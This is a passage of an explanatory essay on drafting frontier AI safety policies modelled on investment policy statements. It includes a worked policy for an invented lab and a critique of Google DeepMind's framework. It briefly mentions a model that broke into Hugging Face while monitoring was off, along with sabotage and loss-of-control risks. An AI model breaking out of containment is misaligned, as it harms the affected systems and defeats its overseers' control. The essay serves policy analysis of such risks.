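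Less serious incidents provide more information. The attack on Hugging Face exposed containment failures without hurting anyone, like the near misses that airlines investigate. Amodei now thinks slowing down would be useful for the same reason. He writes that models in 2023 were too weak to reveal much about how powerful systems go wrong, but current ones are an almost endless source of evidence. But Karnofsky warns that some dangers may appear only in highly advanced systems, which would make those dangers hard to study beforehand.

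Scarce feedback is a reason to keep the details of a rule flexible, such as the choice of tests. Karnofsky says he has very low confidence that he could specify the conditions for a unilateral pause well enough to commit to them. Google DeepMind likewise puts off some safeguards for models beyond the current frontier until a model reaches the relevant level.

But not knowing the details is no reason to take more risk. If an investor didn't know how far shares might fall, a sensible adviser would recommend holding fewer until the investor knew more. A company can likewise leave its tests open to revision while requiring a wider margin of safety, or stronger evidence, before it proceeds.

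Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that requiring stronger evidence is a problem because nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model powerful enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let work continue, so companies might carry on dangerously with official approval. Lifland, Westover's colleague at the AI Futures Project, prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is cruder, but inspectors can count computing power long before they agree on how to measure danger. When feedback is scarce, a drafter may do better with a trigger that is easy to measure than with one that describes the danger precisely.

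### Harm that can't be undone

Norway's wealth fund made up most of its 2008 loss within a year. A rebalancing rule relies on that kind of recovery, because it requires the investor to buy more of an asset that has just fallen. Following the same rule can ruin an investor who has borrowed heavily. Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, lost most of its money in 1998 and needed a $3.6 billion rescue from a group of banks. Many of its trades later recovered, but the fund could not have held them long enough without help. Careful investors therefore add strict limits on borrowing and keep to them even when an opportunity looks attractive.

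A catastrophe would resemble the hedge fund's failure, but with no possible rescue. Small risks of irreversible harm also add up. If each of 50 major releases carried an independent 1 percent risk of permanent disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 39 percent.

Anthropic and OpenAI already use irreversibility to decide which dangers belong in their policies. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a harm include a requirement that it be "instantaneous or irremediable". One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage and irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.

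Waiting for information is more valuable when harm is irreversible, as the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 for the development of natural land. Suppose a model has a 95 percent chance of being safe. Releasing it brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a harm of 100 if it is dangerous, or a harm of only 10 if the company can withdraw it in time. Waiting for further tests reduces the benefit of a safe release to 9.

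| Average result | Company can undo the harm | Company can't undo the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Wait, and tests reveal the truth | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Wait, learn nothing and release | 8.1 | 3.6 |

Given the same chance of danger, a company should release a model now and watch for problems if it can undo the harm, but wait if it can't. Waiting helps only if the company learns something or improves its safeguards in the meantime, so a policy that requires a delay should also specify what work the company must do during it.

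To argue for more than a slowdown, Häggström imagines a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who doesn't know where the edge is. He says the driver needs to stop the car. Westover adds that braking late is unwise even for a driver who knows where the edge is, because the brakes may work less well than expected. A company's brakes include security work and coordination with other labs, which both take months, so Westover's point supports an early trigger even if tests become much more accurate.

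Häggström's metaphor leaves out the other drivers. If any car going over the edge harms everyone, one driver who stops has not made the passengers safe. Amodei also worries about a different kind of permanent harm. He thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, and the advantage they would gain might last as long as the damage from an accident. Someone who fears this outcome as much as an accident can't decide whether a lab should stop just by pointing out that catastrophes are irreversible.

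The two dangers justify different responses depending on how easily a company can reverse a decision. It can usually make up a two-week delay, but it can't recover model weights once it has published them. Withdrawing a model from its own servers is much easier, though that wouldn't undo an attack someone had already carried out. These differences support the strictest rules for steps that are hard to reverse, such as publishing weights or giving a model control over the training of its successors, and looser rules for a limited trial that the company can stop. Google DeepMind's framework recommends security levels for models that exceed its thresholds, but lets the company depart from them if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. An investor with a strict limit on borrowing would not accept an exception like that, because it lets the company make an irreversible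 decision based on a single favourable estimate.

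## A worked draft: a safety policy written like an investment policy statement

Ashdown Labs is an invented AI company with a leading model and several close rivals. The policy below shows how it might write its safety rules in the form of an investment policy statement. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) also takes the perspective of a hypothetical developer. CFA Institute warns that templates almost inevitably leave out things that matter to a particular investor, so another lab could borrow the form of Ashdown's policy but would need its own numbers. The policy covers only one danger, AI that accelerates AI research, so that it fits on a page.

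> **Ashdown Labs: Frontier Safety Policy (illustration)**
>
> 1. *Purpose.* Ashdown adopts this policy to decide in advance how it will respond if AI speeds up its research dangerously, regardless of later pressure from launches, rivals or customer demand.
> 2. *Safety computing.* Ashdown aims to use 15 percent of its computing, measured in chip-hours, for safety work, and allows a range of 12 to 18 percent. Within 15 days of the end of each quarter, an outside auditor publishes the quarter's average share. If it is below 12 percent, Ashdown raises it to at least 13.5 percent within 30 days. If it is above 18 percent, Ashdown publishes an explanation.
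> 3. *Threshold and action line.* The danger threshold is AI progress at twice the pace expected without AI's help. The action line is 1.5 times that pace. The trustees choose an outside evaluator, who estimates the pace every quarter.
> 4. *Response.* If an estimate reaches 1.5, Ashdown releases no new model for 14 days, and the evaluator makes a second estimate. If the second also reaches 1.5, or any estimate reaches 1.75, Ashdown releases no new model until the safeguards in the appendix pass the evaluator's tests. If any estimate reaches 2, Ashdown also stops training more capable models until the safeguards pass and the trustees agree to a restart.
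> 5. *Who acts.* Ruth Carver, the Safety Officer, puts each response into effect within one business day of receiving the estimate. Her pay does not depend on sales or the share price.
> 6. *Overrides.* Only the five trustees, who own no shares in Ashdown, can suspend a response. Four must agree, and they must publish their reasons before the suspension begins. The suspension ends after 30 days.
> 7. *Amendments.* A change that tightens this policy takes effect at once. A change that loosens it takes effect 90 days after Ashdown publishes the new text and its reasons.
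> 8. *Rivals.* If a rival releases a model at least as capable as Ashdown's without comparable safeguards, three trustees may relax a response. They may do so only if the evaluator confirms these facts from evidence that Ashdown did not supply, and finds that the change would not significantly raise the overall risk.

| Choice | Reason |
|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Staff can recognise a launch or a rival as the kind of pressure they planned for. |
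| 15 percent, published quarterly | No research supports this particular figure, but outsiders can check a number. |
| Band of 3 points | Ashdown doesn't have to move chips after every small fluctuation. |
| Action line at 1.5 | An estimate can easily be too low, so a company that waits for 2 may act too late. |
| Outside evaluator | Ashdown's managers would bear the cost of an unwelcome estimate. |
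| Graduated response | A two-week hold is cheap enough for Ashdown to tolerate false alarms. |
| Named officer | Nobody can assume that a colleague was supposed to act. |
| Trustee override with published reasons | The people who decide gain nothing from a launch and have to defend their decision. |
| 90-day wait before loosening | Most episodes of pressure will be over by then. |
| Immediate tightening | Ashdown may need a new safeguard quickly. |
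| Outside evidence about rivals | Every lab has an interest in believing that its rivals are careless. |

The 13.5 percent in clause 2 comes from a sample clause in CFA Institute's institutional guide. Under that clause, when an asset class leaves its range, the investment officer has two business days to bring it back to within half the permitted distance from the target. Stopping short of the target saves some trading, and for Ashdown it means moving fewer chips.

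The second estimate in clause 4 prevents about half of the unnecessary long holds and causes Ashdown to miss very few additional necessary ones. Suppose, as before, that the estimates' errors have a standard deviation of 0.4. If the true pace is 1.2, about 23 percent of checks will lead to a two-week hold, but only 12 percent will lead to the longer one. If the true pace is 2, Ashdown will reach the longer hold 88 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent if a single estimate of 1.5 were enough. The benefit will be smaller if errors in Ashdown's records affect both estimates.

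Ashdown would also need a separate agreement with its evaluator, and could use OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as a starting point. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The pilot's protocols cover dispute resolution, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and publication.

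### An alarm in launch week

Ashdown plans to launch a model on a Thursday. On the Tuesday before, the evaluator sends Carver an estimate of 1.55. Carver must stop the launch by the end of Wednesday, and Ashdown must hold the model back for 14 days while the evaluator makes a second estimate.

Clause 4 is hardest to uphold here because the alarm may well be false. If the true pace is equally likely to be 1.2 or 2, an estimate of 1.55 leaves a 44 percent chance that Ashdown has reached the danger threshold. The chief executive can truthfully tell the trustees that it probably hasn't. But to override the hold, four trustees would have to publish that as their reason for launching 12 days sooner.

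A manager determined to launch would probably start with the word "release", which the policy doesn't define. If 500 customers have been using a preview since the previous week, the manager can argue that the release has already happened. Google DeepMind has an explicit exception of this kind, under which it may skip the full assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the appropriate internal body accepts the risk.

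The manager could also exploit the 14-day limit, because the hold ends even if the second estimate isn't ready. METR's autumn study of Anthropic took eleven weeks. An evaluator with a standing arrangement could work faster, but only if Ashdown handed over its records promptly.

Ashdown could close both gaps by adding two sentences: "No more than 100 people outside Ashdown may use a new model unless the evaluator has delivered an estimate in the past 30 days. A hold lasts until the second estimate arrives." It would also have to apply every hold to previews with more than 100 outside users.

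The change would make launches harder to plan. With only quarterly estimates, Ashdown would be free to launch for about a third of the year, so it would need an extra estimate before most launches. Two extra estimates a year would raise the annual chance of at least one false alarm from 64 to 79 percent if the true pace were 1.2. A slow evaluator could also block a harmless launch, and Ashdown could then do nothing except ask the trustees for an override.

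### A stronger model from a careless rival

Suppose Ashdown is in the longer hold, waiting for its safeguards to pass, when a rival releases a stronger model with few protections. Carver keeps the hold in place. The trustees may relax it under clause 8 only after the evaluator has examined the rival's model and confirmed all the conditions. Under OpenAI's competitor clause, by contrast, OpenAI itself confirms the facts about a rival.

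The requirement for outside evidence is the hardest part of clause 8 to satisfy. Ashdown's policy is about AI research, and the evaluator often can't confirm the most important comparison because it has no access to the rival's research operation. Testing may also take a month, so the clause offers no relief from a two-week hold.

A motivated reader would find the voting rules easier to exploit. An ordinary override needs four trustees, but relaxing a response because of a rival needs only three, so a chief executive with three votes would describe every request as a response to competition. The chief executive could also exploit the word "comparable". If the appendix lists ten safeguards and the rival has nine, the chief executive can point to the one it lacks.

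Ashdown should require four votes in both clauses and list in advance the safeguards the evaluator will compare. It should also limit clause 8 to safeguards against misuse by customers, since a rival's carelessness doesn't justify the risk that a model might escape human control. The narrower clause would also be easier to apply, because the evaluator can test misuse safeguards from outside.

The drawback is that Ashdown might have to keep its other safeguards in place while a less careful company takes its customers. In the earlier example of two labs, a long enough pause by the careful lab increased the total risk. The redrafted clause has no provision for that case, so the chief executive would have to persuade four trustees to approve an ordinary override and renew it every 30 days. That seems better than an automatic exception, because the trustees would have to explain publicly why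 they believed Ashdown was the safer of the two.

### A surge in customer demand

Ashdown starts with 100 units of computing: 15 for safety, 45 for other research and training, and 40 for serving customers. Demand then surges, and Ashdown rents another 36 units for its customers. The safety team still has its 15 units, but its share of the total has fallen from 15 to 11 percent.

Under clause 2, Ashdown must raise the share to at least 13.5 percent, or about 18.4 units out of 136. It could take the missing 3.4 units from other research, which would lose about 7.5 percent of its computing. But the safety team might wait four and a half months for them. If the surge comes at the start of a quarter, the auditor has up to 15 days after the quarter ends to publish the figure, and Ashdown then has another 30 days to correct the shortfall.

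The shortfall tests clause 2 most and exposes a drafting mistake in clause 5. Carver must act when the evaluator sends her an estimate, but the policy assigns nobody to move chips when the computing share is too low. The head of research and the head of sales can each say that the other should give up capacity.

They could also agree to count more things as safety work. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI's new monitoring, which checks every token (a small piece of text) that a model processes, adds roughly 20 percent to the computing required. If Ashdown ran similar monitoring on all its customer traffic, it would use about 12.7 of the 76 customer units. Counting those units as safety work would raise the share from 11 to 20 percent without giving safety researchers any more chips. The band's upper limit of 18 percent helps here, because Ashdown would have to explain publicly why the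 share had risen above it.

Counting chip-hours creates another loophole. Suppose Ashdown gives the safety team 15 of every 100 chips, but those chips are old and run at a third of the speed of the rest. The team then has 15 percent of the chip-hours but only 5.6 percent of the computing power. Ashdown could close the loophole by measuring the team's share by what the chips would cost to rent.

A better version of clause 2 would read: "Ashdown spends 25 percent of its research computing, valued at market rental prices, on safety research. The band is 5 percentage points on either side. Monitoring models in use does not count as safety research. Ruth Carver may reassign chips to restore the share." The new target matches the 15 units out of 60 that Ashdown first devoted to safety. Renting more chips for customers wouldn't change the share. If Ashdown couldn't rent any and moved 4 units from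 safety to customers, the share would fall to 19.6 percent, just below the band.

The new wording also creates problems. The auditor would have to decide which research counts as safety work, even though much safety research also makes models more capable. Managers might skimp on monitoring because it would no longer help them meet the target. That would be dangerous; Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't running this monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face. So Ashdown should include monitoring among the safeguards the evaluator tests, and Carver would need authority to interrupt research that managers considered urgent.

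CFA Institute's guide also has an example of a shortfall that nobody can fix quickly. A pension fund that has promised money to private equity acknowledges in its policy that it will stay below its private equity target for some time. Ashdown could do the same when chips are scarce, provided it published a date for reaching its target.

### Questions for any published policy

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve published policies and identifies the parts they share. A reader also needs to judge how well those parts would withstand the pressures in the three tests. These questions should help:

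1. What condition brings the rule into operation, and can anyone outside the company check it?
2. Does the company act before its models reach the danger level?
3. What must it do, and could it do that tomorrow?
4. Who decides, and what would they lose by refusing a release?
5. Who can make an exception, and will the public learn of it?
6. How long must a looser rule wait before it takes effect?
7. What evidence about rivals would let the company do less?
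8. Who would notice a breach, and what could they do about it?

### Google DeepMind's framework

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published on 17 April 2026, was still the latest in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*).

| Question | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|
| Condition | Descriptions in words, which the company applies with outside experts "as needed" |
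| Early action | Yes, through "alert thresholds" slightly below the danger levels |
| Required response | A response plan, whose details the company may settle only when a model reaches the level |
| Who decides | "The appropriate governance function", without a name |
| Exceptions | No separate procedure, but the company may accept less than the recommended security |
| Wait before loosening | None; review at least once a year |
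| Evidence about rivals | The company's own assessment |
| Breaches | Internal review of compliance; no promise of an outside audit |

The alert thresholds are the framework's best feature. They resemble Ashdown's action line, and the company may lower them if faster progress makes its safety margin inadequate. But the company may also move a threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the danger level. This is sensible after a false alarm, but nobody outside the company has to agree that the alarm was false.

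Google has already released models that reached an alert threshold. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to technology companies' documents, reproduces part of the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the card, the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but not the danger level, and Google was continuing to apply safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework allows a launch to go ahead once the company has established that the model is below the danger level. If an Ashdown model reached the action line in launch week, the launch would have to wait.

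The required response is also weaker during development. When a model reaches a danger level, Google DeepMind must show before a public release that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. If the danger level concerns AI research, the company must also show this before high-risk internal use. To train the model further, it needs only adequate security for the weights.

The governance section is a single paragraph about clearly defined responsibilities and names no officer or committee. The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls it thin. If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company only "aims" to share relevant information with governments.

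Google discloses more in practice than this wording requires. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), has sections on independent outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but none under the heading for loss of control. In the same report, Google says it found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. The framework defines the corresponding danger level as progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no number for "substantially", so readers can't tell how close Google is to it.

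Version 3.1 is stricter than the previous version in some ways. It added earlier warning levels for less severe harm and raised the recommended security for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. The most useful next step would be for Google to name the body that decides on releases and require an outside expert's agreement before the company raises an alert threshold that one of its models has just reached. Google could do both without publishing sensitive test results.
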